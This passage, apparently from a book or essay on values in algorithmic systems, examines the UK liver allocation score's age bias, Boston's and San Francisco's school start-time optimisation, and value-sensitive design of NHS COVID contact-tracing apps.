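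The designers chose five years because data for that length of follow-up were readily available and data for longer follow-up were not, as they explained in a passage that Narayanan and colleagues quote. A lifetime estimate, such as the 35 years in the example, would have relied heavily on extrapolation, because patients with thirty years of follow-up had their operations thirty years ago, with older methods. It would also have favoured the young so strongly that some people would have objected on behalf of the old.

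Still, the choice depended on the domain assumption that patients who gain the most in five years also gain the most overall. The designers could have tested this roughly by ranking the same patients over several plausible periods. If the order changed, choosing the length of follow-up meant deciding whose years of life to count, and the committee responsible for the scheme should have made that decision openly.

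A patient group warned of the problem through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began, writing that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". Children and small adults had priority for small livers, but other young adults would compete with everyone else. The group added that a young person who dies loses more expected years of life, and that a long wait can take away the years when people start careers and families.

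So the designers did hear from the people affected, which the developer of the care-management software may never have done. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the warning had no effect, but suggest that the developers may not have realized how large the age effect would be. Public information about the scheme emphasized the inputs, such as age and blood results. Someone who checks only the inputs can miss the effect of the target variable.

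### How large the age effect is

A modelling study published in 2024 measured the effect using records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between December 2002 and November 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data showing they were ill enough for the waiting list. The researchers combined blood results and ages with representative synthetic data, calculated each person's predicted survival as the TBS would, and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over.

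The researchers checked whether one group was more ill by using established measures of severity, including the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), which doctors calculate from blood tests. The median UKELD score was identical in the two groups, but the TBS predictions differed.

| Median result | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
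| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients' median score was almost twice that of the younger patients. Nearly all of the gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, where the medians differed by 598 days. Predicted survival after a transplant differed by only 26 days, as expected if the cap makes that half of the score nearly constant.

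An older patient with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could reach a score likely to bring the offer of a liver. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease, to reach such a score. American and Eurotransplant programmes did not rank patients by age.

These are modelled scores from one unit, partly built on synthetic data, so they don't show how many young patients missed a liver. They also don't show whether the predictions for patients without a transplant are right. The researchers warned about the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data. One possible bias comes from doctors' past decisions. If doctors quickly found livers for young patients who were deteriorating, the records would contain few deaths among young people on the list, and a model trained on those records could underestimate how dangerous it is for young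 patients to wait.

### Patients with cancer

The scheme had already produced an odd result for people with liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out that changing only a patient's diagnosis, from no cancer to cancer, made the waiting-list model predict a longer life without a transplant. That lowered the benefit score, and during roughly the first three years of the scheme patients with cancer rarely received livers through the TBS.

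The designers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, on data from different sources. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable on its own, so the error appeared only when someone put the same patient through both. A reader who replied to their essay cited a defence of the score in *The Lancet*, which argued that patients with cancer often have more stable livers and that some do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower priority for some of them, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen their predicted survival. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a benefit score with a single model for both groups,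 which would at least make the comparison consistent.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the weights and baseline survival curves in October 2022. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter, it set the weight for being in hospital to zero. Neither change removed the five-year limit. Monitoring had revealed the cancer problem because a whole diagnostic group had visibly stopped receiving livers. The age effect followed from the objective, and re-estimating the weights could not remove it.

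### Deaths fell

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly after the scheme began, and that survival from the day of joining the list improved. Survival after the operation did not get worse. In the first two years the scheme used the TBS to offer 68% of livers from donors after brain death, so the score plausibly contributed to these results.

The later record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died within a year of joining the list or left it in that time because their condition had worsened. Since then, the figure has varied between 6% and 12%. This period includes the pandemic, when NHS Blood and Transplant suspended offers to named patients for several months in 2020. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the national list, because both began on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues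 suspect that most of the benefit came from sharing livers across regions and measuring need better.

There is also a case for giving older patients priority. According to the Edinburgh study, livers moved from younger to older patients after the scheme began and death rates evened out across ages, which suggests that older people had previously faced a higher risk of dying on the list. Putting them first is well justified if the main aim is to prevent deaths among people waiting, but it is a serious fault if the aim is to gain as many life-years as possible. NHS Blood and Transplant had promised progress on both aims, and the five-year limit hid how far they conflict.

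The dispute became public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she learned by accident that the score existed, asked the health service about it, and was repeatedly told she would not understand. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal. She learned how strongly age affected her ranking from an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

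NHS Blood and Transplant disputes this, replying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the TBS over three financial years and another 285 had received liver-only transplants by other routes. More than two thirds of these young recipients therefore got their livers without the TBS. The figures disprove the claim that young people can never get a liver through the TBS, but they don't show whether young patients have the same chance as equally ill older ones. That comparison would require knowing how many patients were waiting and how ill they were.

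Trivedi said that patients found the age effect particularly unfair because younger people had often been born with liver disease or developed it in childhood, while drinking and other habits more often contributed to older people's illness. This argument is about who deserves a liver, so better survival data would not settle it. Few committees would want to set a penalty for drinking, and they can agree much more easily on a calculation that leaves the question out.

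### Rewriting the requirements in 2025

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme's aims as well as its formula. In March, the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients and families to help decide whether the scheme should continue in its current form. In April, seven patient organisations replied jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but repeated the objection from 2015 that a five-year count underestimates the benefit to younger people. More data had accumulated since, and they asked the reviewers to consider giving more weight to later years.

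They also raised quality of life, which neither survival model includes. One patient had waited more than three years and could do little except sleep on the sofa. Another had itched day and night until normal life was impossible. Under its selection policy, NHS Blood and Transplant accepts impaired quality of life as a reason for a transplant, so a patient can join the list because life has become unbearable, but the TBS does not take this into account.

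In September, PSC Support set out the main draft recommendations in *NLOS*, its response to the review. The reviewers wanted to refine the scheme's objectives and calculate priority from need. They recognised that the risk of death alone does not capture need, and recommended adding quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. They also recommended that age no longer be used as an unadjusted variable.

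The last two changes depend on each other. If the scheme dropped predicted survival after surgery and ranked people only by M1, the five-year limit on life with a transplant would no longer matter, but older patients would still come first because M1 predicts that they die sooner. Ranking by UKELD alone would have put the two age groups in the Edinburgh sample roughly level, but it would have left out the exhaustion and itching that the patients described. Ranking by need also means giving up some of the original aim of gaining life-years, and someone has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

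Quality of life is hard to put into a formula. The review found a lack of validated tools for measuring it in these patients, so a questionnaire would need the same tests of construct validity as any other proxy. Patients and doctors would also know that reporting a worse quality of life could get a patient a liver sooner.

The reviewers proposed using exception points to bring cancer and variant syndromes into one system. These points are standard additions to the score for people whose diagnosis makes the ordinary calculation unsuitable. They can correct a group's disadvantage only after someone has recognised the group, and PSC Support wants that done before the new system starts. The draft called for an appeals process to be set up immediately for individuals the formula fails. It also recommended a calculator that patients and doctors could use to see a score. Meredith had needed both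 but had found only a calculator, which came from outside the official scheme.

Changing the allocation rules may be easier than putting the changes into practice. According to PSC Support, the review found that earlier agreed changes to the scheme had not been implemented for more than five years. The charity wants computer systems that can be updated promptly when changes are agreed. Until a new scheme has proved fair, it also wants centres to remain free to choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because some doctors have used that freedom to help PSC patients who rank low under the TBS.

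The review committee had finished its work by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe had co-written a 2023 criticism of the score's treatment of cancer patients.

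## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

The British liver scheme's score hid a conflict between its two aims. Boston's school district, by contrast, named several aims when it set out to change its start times in 2016. It asked thousands of people about them, and researchers then balanced the aims in a single optimisation. The new timetable met the stated aims very well, but parents were so angry that the district dropped it about two weeks after announcing it.

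### Four aims and a bus fleet

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that over 74% of Boston's high school students started school before 8 a.m. Puberty delays the body clock, so teenagers cannot easily make up for an early start by going to bed earlier. Researchers have linked early starts to poorer grades, depression and traffic accidents, and the American Academy of Pediatrics advises against starting school before 8:30 a.m. for teenagers.

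The better times also went mostly to better-off families. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, and according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, 30% of Black students started before 8 a.m., compared with 10% of White students. A 1990 policy had sorted the schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 that were supposed to swap times every five years, but the district never enforced the swaps.

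Districts stagger start times so that one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning. Transport took more than 10% of Boston's $1 billion school budget, partly because parents choose from a list of about ten schools, which sends buses across the whole city. Ten employees spent thousands of hours drawing the routes by hand, so the district could hardly work out what a different timetable would cost.

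In 2017 the district held a competition for a better method. Dimitris Bertsimas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won it. By then the district had begun consulting the public, which led to four objectives for new start times. As many high school students as possible should start after 8 a.m., and as few elementary pupils as possible should finish after 4 p.m. Schools with many special education pupils should have priority, and money saved on buses should go to classrooms. The district wanted to do all this equitably.

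### The new bus routes

The team's routing algorithm, BiRD (Bi-objective Routing Decomposition), first assigns pupils to stops, using as few stops as it can without making anyone walk too far. It then builds each school's trips by starting at a random stop and repeatedly adding the stop that lengthens the trip least. When the bus is full or the ride gets too long, it starts a new trip. It repeats the trip-building many times, then picks the best set of trips that covers every stop.

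BiRD does this several times for each school, varying the weight it gives to the number of buses and to the time pupils spend on them. One plan may need a few long trips, and another a larger number of short ones. It then chooses the plans for all schools together, to minimise the number of buses in the whole district. Some schools get a plan that looks wasteful on its own, because short trips free the buses in time for the next school. On simulated districts, having two plans per school instead of one improved the result by 20%. Finally, BiRD gives each bus its itinerary for the day.

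The district adopted these routes. BiRD's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual routes, but the district cautiously removed only 50 in the first year. Bertsimas and colleagues reported a saving of almost $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. By 2019 the algorithm was in its third year of use. It produced a master plan each summer, which staff adjusted by hand during the school year.

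### Start times as a weighted sum

Choosing start times was a separate problem. The team needed to know the bus costs of any possible timetable, but there were far too many timetables to work out routes for each. They therefore built a proxy based on how well pairs of bus trips fit together. If a bus can finish trip R and begin trip R′ after a gap of Δt minutes, the pair has the cost

c(R, R′) = −(T − Δt) / T, for Δt < T

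where T is the longest gap that still counts as useful. If the gap is longer, or the bus cannot reach the second school on time, the cost is 0. Lower is better, so a pair with no gap scores −1, and with T set at 30 minutes a ten-minute gap scores about −0.67. Adding up the trips of two schools gives a cost for every combination of their start times.

The team noticed that minimising this proxy, which considered only two schools at a time, left too few schools with early or late starts and so increased the number of buses. They added a second term that rewards spreading start times out. On one simulated district, the corrected method needed 136 buses, while simply balancing the routes across three start times needed 151.

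The other aims became costs as well. A 7:30 start at a high school has a high cost, and so does a finish after 4 p.m. at an elementary school. For fairness, the team could add the squared difference between the average costs of two groups of schools. The program then looks for the timetable that minimises

Σ_α η_α Σ_{S,S′} c_α(S, t_S, S′, t_S′)

Here t_S is the start time of school S, c_α is the cost under aim α of starting schools S and S′ at times t_S and t_S′, and η_α is the weight of that aim. The program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this until it finds no more improvements.

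This is multi-objective optimisation, with weights that set how much of one objective to trade for another. An invented example shows how much one weight can matter. A high school with 600 students starts at 7:30 and an elementary school with 400 pupils starts at 8:30, and the same ten buses serve both. The district could swap the two times, or start both schools at 8:30 and run 16 buses. It decides that 100 teenagers starting at 7:30 are as bad as 5 extra buses, and that moving 100 pupils of any age by an hour is as bad as w extra buses. It then chooses the timetable with the lowest total.

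| Timetable | Buses | Teenagers starting at 7:30 | Pupils moved by an hour | Total, w = 0 | Total, w = 2 | Total, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 600 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Swap | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Both at 8:30 | 16 | 0 | 600 | 16 | 28 | 46 |

When w is 0, disruption to people's routines doesn't count, and the swap is the best option by a wide margin. When w is 2, the district pays for six more buses and keeps the elementary school's start time. When w is 5, the district changes nothing, and the teenagers still start at 7:30. A constraint could also protect the younger children. If no school may start more than 30 minutes earlier than before, the swap is ruled out whatever the weights, and the program starts both schools at 8:30 even when w is 0.

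### The timetable of December 2017

The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district, which chose a scenario labeled "Optimal" in their paper. It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. The researchers estimated that it would free up to $18 million for classrooms. It would also have spread the desirable start times, between 8 and 9 a.m., more evenly across racial and ethnic groups. According to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, about 54% of students in each major group would have started in that hour. Under the old timetable, the highest share was 39%, among White students.

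To achieve this, the plan changed the start times of 84% of schools. The median change was an hour, but some families faced a move from 9:30 to 7:15.

On 6 December the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for the new policy, which set the criteria that future timetables should optimise. The district announced each school's start time the next day. A petition against the new times gathered over 8,000 signatures, and parents came to a committee meeting with signs that read "Families over algorithms". On 22 December the district decided not to go ahead with the new times. Bertsimas and colleagues describe this as a delay to allow more time to adjust the weights and constraints, but by 2019 the city had made no sweeping change to its start times.

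### What the model counted

None of the four objectives counted against an early start for elementary schools, and two favored it. When high schools moved out of the earliest slot, other schools had to fill it or the district would need more buses. An elementary school that starts at 7:15 also finishes well before 4 p.m.

The method could have taken the size of each change into account by penalising every start time except the current one, with a larger penalty for a larger move. In their appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list "limiting change from the current bell times" among the aims they explored with the district. But it is not among the four objectives, and the paper reports neither a weight for it in the chosen timetable nor a maximum move. The paper does report a constraint that kept large neighbouring high schools from finishing at the same time and crowding public transport stops.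 Any limit on changes in the model allowed moves of more than two hours, and any penalty was too weak to keep most schools at their existing times.

The model had no separate term for parents' work and childcare. These could affect it only through a survey, begun in autumn 2016, in which parents and staff rated start times from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 1, averaged them by school and gave parents twice the weight of staff. A low rating for 7:15 might reflect a parent's shift at work, a dark bus stop or a child who sleeps badly, but the model received only the number. The survey also measured which times people liked, not how hard it would be for them to give up a time they had already arranged their lives around.

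Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell from the survey whether work schedules led richer and poorer households to want different start times for their younger children.

The district then gave most of these ratings little weight, because every start time had supporters and critics at every school and each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses. It turned to the broader objectives instead, although the model still used the preference score for schools with many special education pupils.

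Families with children at several schools seem to have been left out altogether. The method could link the times of two schools, and the paper suggests doing this for schools that share sports or other activities, but it does not mention siblings. Under the new timetable, some parents would have spent 90 minutes getting their children out of the house and managed up to three bus schedules.

### Why families objected

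One explanation is that the model lacked a limit on extreme results. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito writes that the team could have added constraints to rule out outcomes such as a school day ending at 1:30 p.m., which particularly exasperated some parents. Ito, an MIT professor, had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan before he met the researchers and came to see its merits. Goodman suggests giving more weight to stability, especially for families with children in different schools, but adds that this would have meant less equity. The old timetable favoured some groups, so a rule protecting existing times would also protect their advantage.

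A less flattering explanation is that privileged families were defending good start times. The researchers showed Ito a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all of them were White, though White families made up about 15% of the district's school population. The researchers also noticed that most critics at the committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. Bertsimas said the people who favoured the status quo had the most to lose.

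But a photograph of a meeting shows only the people who were able and willing to attend. The NAACP, which campaigns for the rights of Black Americans, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan, arguing that lower-income households have less flexibility and would find it hard to adjust. The district had measured fairness by who got the desirable times, and its plan was very fair by that measure, but these organisations were concerned with who could cope with the change. A parent who cannot move a shift may lose more from a new start time than a parent who can work from home, even if their children's start times change by the same amount.

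Others blame the consultation, which reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings. In the Bay State Banner, the Boston Education Justice Alliance accepted that most parents at the meetings had supported later starts for high schools. But it said that nobody had asked them about earlier starts for elementary schools, and that they did not know the process would increase the number of schools starting at 7:30 or earlier. Families first saw their own school's new time after the committee had voted.

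This explanation is probably the most useful to anyone designing a similar system, because it suggests how the district could have found the missing limit. People often can't list their requirements in advance. A parent asked whether teenagers should sleep longer will think about teenagers, but when she sees a timetable that sends her five-year-old to school at 7:15, she will remember that her own shift starts at 8 and that the after-school club closes at 4. If the district had shown families several draft timetables before the vote, it would have heard such objections while it could still change the weights.

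Ito thinks people who understood the aims would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole. Goodman is less confident, and allows that too many families might have rejected the change no matter how well anyone explained it. Drafts would not have removed the underlying conflict, because some schools have to start early unless the city pays for more buses. In 2018 the *Boston Globe* published a simulation that let readers vary cost, parents' preferences and student health and see the effects, but by then the district had withdrawn the plan.

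### San Francisco starts from the options

Delarue and Martin changed their approach when San Francisco's school district asked for help in December 2020. With Zhen Lian of Yale, they describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. They argue that a district needs researchers to compute good timetables, and that researchers need the district to tell them its priorities. The work is slow if each side has to wait for the other at every step, so the researchers tried to give officials a way to explore timetables on their own.

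This required speed more than precision. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the team used a much simpler approximation of bus costs. The program could then produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. The team also stopped looking for the single best timetable and instead collected a few thousand that were good enough and stayed within the bus budget. Officials ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to add constraints and see the best remaining options. For each option, they could see the transport cost, the community's preferences and the disruption to existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the study's publisher. Boston's four objectives had left out disruption.

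By April 2021 the district had a new timetable in which every school started at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Before the pandemic, its schools had started at as many as 18 different times. Many neighbouring elementary schools also finished at the same time so that their teachers could train together. All 133 schools changed their schedules in 2021, and the district saved more than $5 million a year on buses. Delarue and his colleagues call this the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States.

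San Francisco changed a larger share of its schools than Boston had planned to, so the number of schools affected cannot by itself explain Boston's failure. But the cities' circumstances also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new method. A 2019 California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 by 2022, so San Francisco could not keep its old timetable as Boston did. Its pupils were also learning online when officials chose the new times. Delarue called this a chance to start with a clean slate, and families whose school run had already stopped probably had less of a routine to protect. The spreadsheet's users were mainly officials, so San Francisco's experience does not show what would have happened if thousands of parents had tried it.

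In 2022 the researchers surveyed about 27,000 parents and staff, and a majority of those from elementary schools approved of the changes. *Surprise?* (2023), a student's poster from Georgia Tech, found more mixed reactions in 6,304 responses, mostly from parents. Satisfaction averaged 3.26 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is very satisfied. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, compared with 2.73 for those who got their second and 1.84 for those who got their third. African American families averaged 2.98. At some schools fewer than 10% of families replied. Reweighting the answers to match the district's population barely changed the average, but reweighting cannot correct for unhappy parents who never answered.

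*Optimization Meets Participation* later extended the idea to the zones that determine which San Francisco schools a child can attend. Often no map can meet all the conditions people want, so the paper's tool helps them find which ones they could relax. Boston might have had the same problem if it had promised every family a limit on changes to school start times.

In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) replaced the spreadsheet with a chatbot that can run an optimisation program. They tested it on a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three start times, which allows 59,049 timetables. Other language models played principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden formula for scoring timetables. The chatbot found the best timetable for the simulated person 17% of the time when that person tried to explain everything in one message,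 and 65% of the time when the two could discuss and revise proposals.

That supports showing people options early, though the task is easier with hidden formulas than with real parents, who may change their minds about what matters. Each simulated person also negotiated alone, but in Boston a better time for one school often meant a worse time for another.

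## Contact-tracing apps and value-sensitive design

Boston's model received families' wishes as ratings from 1 to 7, without the reasons behind them. Value-sensitive design, which turns stakeholders' values into technical requirements, starts with the reasons. COVID-19 contact-tracing apps are a hard case for the method because their designers had to protect health, privacy and autonomy at once, and governments wanted the apps within months.

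A contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which other phones running the app come close. When a user tests positive for the virus, the app warns the owners of phones that were nearby for long enough. These apps follow a risk-scoring rule and need not contain a learned model, but somebody still has to decide what to score and whom to warn, as with a learned system. *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact* describes the rule in the National Health Service (NHS) app for England and Wales. An encounter was high-risk if two people spent at least fifteen minutes within two metres of each other, and the score also reflected how infectious the infected user probably was that day.

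### Stakeholders and investigations

A team that follows the method begins by listing the people a system will affect. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with the system, from indirect stakeholders, who feel its effects without using it. For a tracing app, the direct stakeholders include phone owners and public health staff. The indirect stakeholders include a child whose father has to isolate, a shop that loses its cashier for ten days, and people without smartphones, who get no warning.

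The team then carries out three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, it works out which values are at stake, what they mean and where they may conflict. In the empirical one, it learns what stakeholders need and fear through interviews, surveys, observation or invented stories about the system in use. A story about a tracing app might feature a manager who inspects every employee's phone at the start of a shift. In the technical one, the team studies how existing technology helps or harms the values, and builds and tests its own designs. Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) that these investigations overlap and repeat. For example, a prototype may reveal a conflict that nobody had considered, so the team returns to the conceptual investigation.

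Designers should not build in every value that stakeholders state. Some people, for example, find it important to treat others differently because of their race. Van de Poel therefore wants teams to examine whether there are good reasons to pursue each stated value, and to stay open to values that nobody mentioned.

### From values to norms to requirements

"Protect privacy" is too vague to implement, and people mean different things by it. Van de Poel describes three conceptions. If privacy means secrecy, an app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, people may share whatever they like, provided they know how others will use it and can change their minds. If it means that information should go only where it is appropriate in context, a patient's results may go to her doctor but not to her employer. An app that sends lists of contacts to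 a health service's server does badly on secrecy, but with consent and strict rules on access it could satisfy the other two. Two teams could both promise privacy and build opposite systems. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) write in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that designers often overlook this.

Once the team has chosen a conception, it can use van de Poel's values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms for promoting or respecting those values in this setting in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. Aizenberg and van den Hoven divide privacy into three norms: informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. Informed consent leads to the requirement that users actively opt in. Confidentiality leads to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them.

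Each item exists "for the sake of" something on the level above, in one of four ways. It can be a means, as using random codes instead of names is a means to confidentiality. It can be a goal that contributes to a larger one, as fast test results contribute to early warnings. It can enable something without contributing to it directly. For example, the app can't warn anyone unless Bluetooth keeps running while the phone is in a pocket. Or it can remove an obstacle, as payments to people who isolate do, because some of them can't afford to lose a week's wages.

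A team can test these links in both directions. Going up, it asks what each requirement is for. If nobody knows, the requirement may be unnecessary, or it may serve a value nobody has named yet. Going down, it asks whether each norm is an appropriate response to its value and whether the norms together are sufficient, two conditions from van de Poel's original 2013 account. The team can also suppose that the design meets every requirement and look for a way it could still violate the norm.

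The links are weaker than in the rule of Zave and Jackson, because no level of the hierarchy follows logically from another. People have to argue for each link, and an argument that works in one setting can fail in the next. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) proposes a partly formal version, in which a combination of norms "counts as" a value in a stated context:

In context c: consent ∧ confidentiality ∧ erasure counts as privacy

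The lowest-level requirements refer only to a system's inputs and outputs, so an observer can check them while the system runs and trace the results back to the values. Those results are reliable only if people interpreted the values well when they wrote the requirements as formulas.

### A hierarchy for a tracing app

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, adapt the method to AI because a system that learns can drift away from the values its designers built in. They imagine a neural network that picks tax returns for inspection. Even if the designers remove ethnicity and the postcodes that could stand in for it, the network may learn an unforeseen biased pattern that is hard to detect. They therefore extend the method to a system's whole life, with monitoring and redesign after launch.

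They also separate values that a design promotes from values that it must respect. This gives a team a reason to treat a value as an objective if the design promotes it, or as a constraint if the design must respect it.

Their example is Germany's Corona Datenspende, which they call a contact-tracing app. It collected data on volunteers' heart rates, sleep and activity from smartwatches and phones to map possible infections by postcode, but it did not log contacts between phones. Many of the worries they discuss still concern contact tracing, and the table applies their approach to an app that traces contacts.

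| Value | Norm | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Health (promoted) | People learn quickly that they may be infected | Detect phones within two metres for fifteen minutes; warn contacts within hours of a positive test |
| Privacy (respected) | Nobody else can find out whom a user has met | Use random codes; store contacts on the phone; delete them automatically after a set period |
| Autonomy (respected) | People decide freely whether to take part | Make installation voluntary; ask again before warning contacts; forbid employers and transport companies to demand the app |

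Programmers cannot implement the last requirement because it takes a law or a government policy, so a team that writes down only technical requirements would miss it. Umbrello and van de Poel report fears that employers might require an officially voluntary app, and that people would respond by switching off their phones.

Deletion passes the upward test because it serves confidentiality and does little harm to health, since old contacts soon stop mattering for infection. The downward test shows that the privacy requirements are insufficient to guarantee confidentiality. A man who met only his daughter this week will know who tested positive when the warning arrives, even if the app used random codes, kept everything on his phone and deleted it on time. If the designers hid the day of the contact, he would still guess who it was, and he would no longer know how long to isolate.

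Autonomy conflicts with health more directly. An app can log a contact only if both people use it. If a share p of the population uses the app and people mix at random, it can log at most p² of all contacts, which is about 8% when 28% of people use it and 31% when 56% do. Asking permission again before each round of warnings lowers the figure further. Compulsory use would probably stop more infections, but the hierarchy rules it out because the team has classed autonomy as a constraint.

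Some effects depend on how people behave, which a diagram can't predict. Sixty Dutch scientists and other experts warned their government in an open letter that an app might give people a false sense of security. When Britain tried its first app on the Isle of Wight, the local news site OnTheWight described, in *96 per cent of iPhones were not detectable*, a supermarket shopper who was not keeping a distance and said, "It's OK, we've got the App!" One remark is weak evidence, but it suggests a false domain assumption, that people with the app would stay careful. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend trials that start very small and grow, as with new drugs, and criticise the direct launch of Corona Datenspende.

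### Two NHS apps and the limits of the phone

The British government stopped its first contact-tracing app after a trial. The app used a central server to work out who had been near whom. Germany, Italy and Denmark had already switched from centralised designs to a decentralised one, built on technology from Apple and Google, in which the phones do the matching. According to BBC News' *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model*, from June 2020, the decentralised design makes it harder for authorities or hackers to identify people, but gives epidemiologists less data.

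The centralised app on the Isle of Wight detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. If half the phones in a room were iPhones, it would have detected about 40% of the phones. Apple restricted how other developers' apps could use Bluetooth, and they could exchange signals reliably in the background only through the Apple–Google system. In tests that system detected 99% of both kinds of phone, but it was worse at judging distance. It sometimes could not distinguish a phone in a pocket one metre away from a phone in a hand three metres away. To protect health, the app had to detect other phones and judge how far away they were, and neither design did both well.

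On 18 June the UK government announced that it would work with Apple and Google. Its *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* concedes that developers could not solve the detection problem in the existing app. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, blamed Apple for refusing to change its system. Google replied that the two companies had consulted public health experts and supplied only a set of functions for others to build on.

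In Jackson's terms, the app's designers had relied on the assumption that their software could listen for other phones while the phone's owner was doing something else. This was false for iPhones. The health service could only adapt to the restriction, but Apple, which had imposed it, could have changed it. A values hierarchy has no obvious place for a constraint that depends on another organisation's decision. A government might decide after long consultation that privacy means control, and that citizens may consent to share their contacts with epidemiologists. But if the makers of the operating systems have built for secrecy, the government can implement only that conception of privacy. A technical investigation should therefore cover what the platform permits, and who could change it, before the team commits to an interpretation of a value.

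The decentralised app launched across England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Before the app was trialled, Boseley (2020) reported in the *Guardian* article *England’s Covid contact-tracing app will reach 70% of those at risk* that it would find seven in ten users who had spent more than 15 minutes within two metres of an infected user, and would wrongly tell some others to isolate. Developers later improved the distance estimates by using a newer version of the Apple–Google technology, according to the UK government's *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*.

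### Infections averted

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimates in two ways how many cases the app prevented by the end of 2020. A model of how warnings work gave 284,000, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000. A comparison of neighbouring local authorities with similar case numbers before the launch but different levels of app use gave 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. About 1.9 million cases occurred in the period. People used the app more in rural and better-off areas, so the second estimate may include infections that careful residents would have avoided anyway. The model leaves out people who kept their distance because they knew the app was recording their contacts.

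Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the model to the whole first year. For each day they calculated

cases averted = n × p × f × r × c

where n is the number of warnings and p the share of warned people who were infected. The next factor, f, is the fraction of their infectious period between the warning and the moment they would have found out some other way. The last two are r, the proportion by which a warning reduced their risky contacts, and c, the number of later infections each would have set off. The total came to about one million cases and 9,600 deaths, with ranges of 450,000 to 1.4 million cases and 4,600 to 13,000 deaths.

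The app reported n well, but r was largely an assumption, set at 60% until May 2021 and 40% after that. The uncertainty is partly due to privacy protections. The app sent the researchers only minimal, anonymous totals, so they could not follow warned people to see who isolated or fell ill. Apple, Google and the British privacy regulator had all approved what the app could collect. It is also reasonable to require that the government can find out whether the app works, and keeping data private limits how well anyone can meet that requirement. Kendall and colleagues judged the app favourably, but *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* sets out to explain why digital tracing was less effective than people had expected.

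### The isolation notices of July 2021

The app's warnings also kept people at home. Wymant and colleagues found that about 6% of the people warned in 2020 later reported a positive test, so for each person who did, about sixteen others were told to isolate. The share infected was probably higher than 6%, since many people without symptoms could not get a free test. The 6% figure is close to the 6.9% for close contacts found by human tracers, so the app was about as selective as manual tracing.

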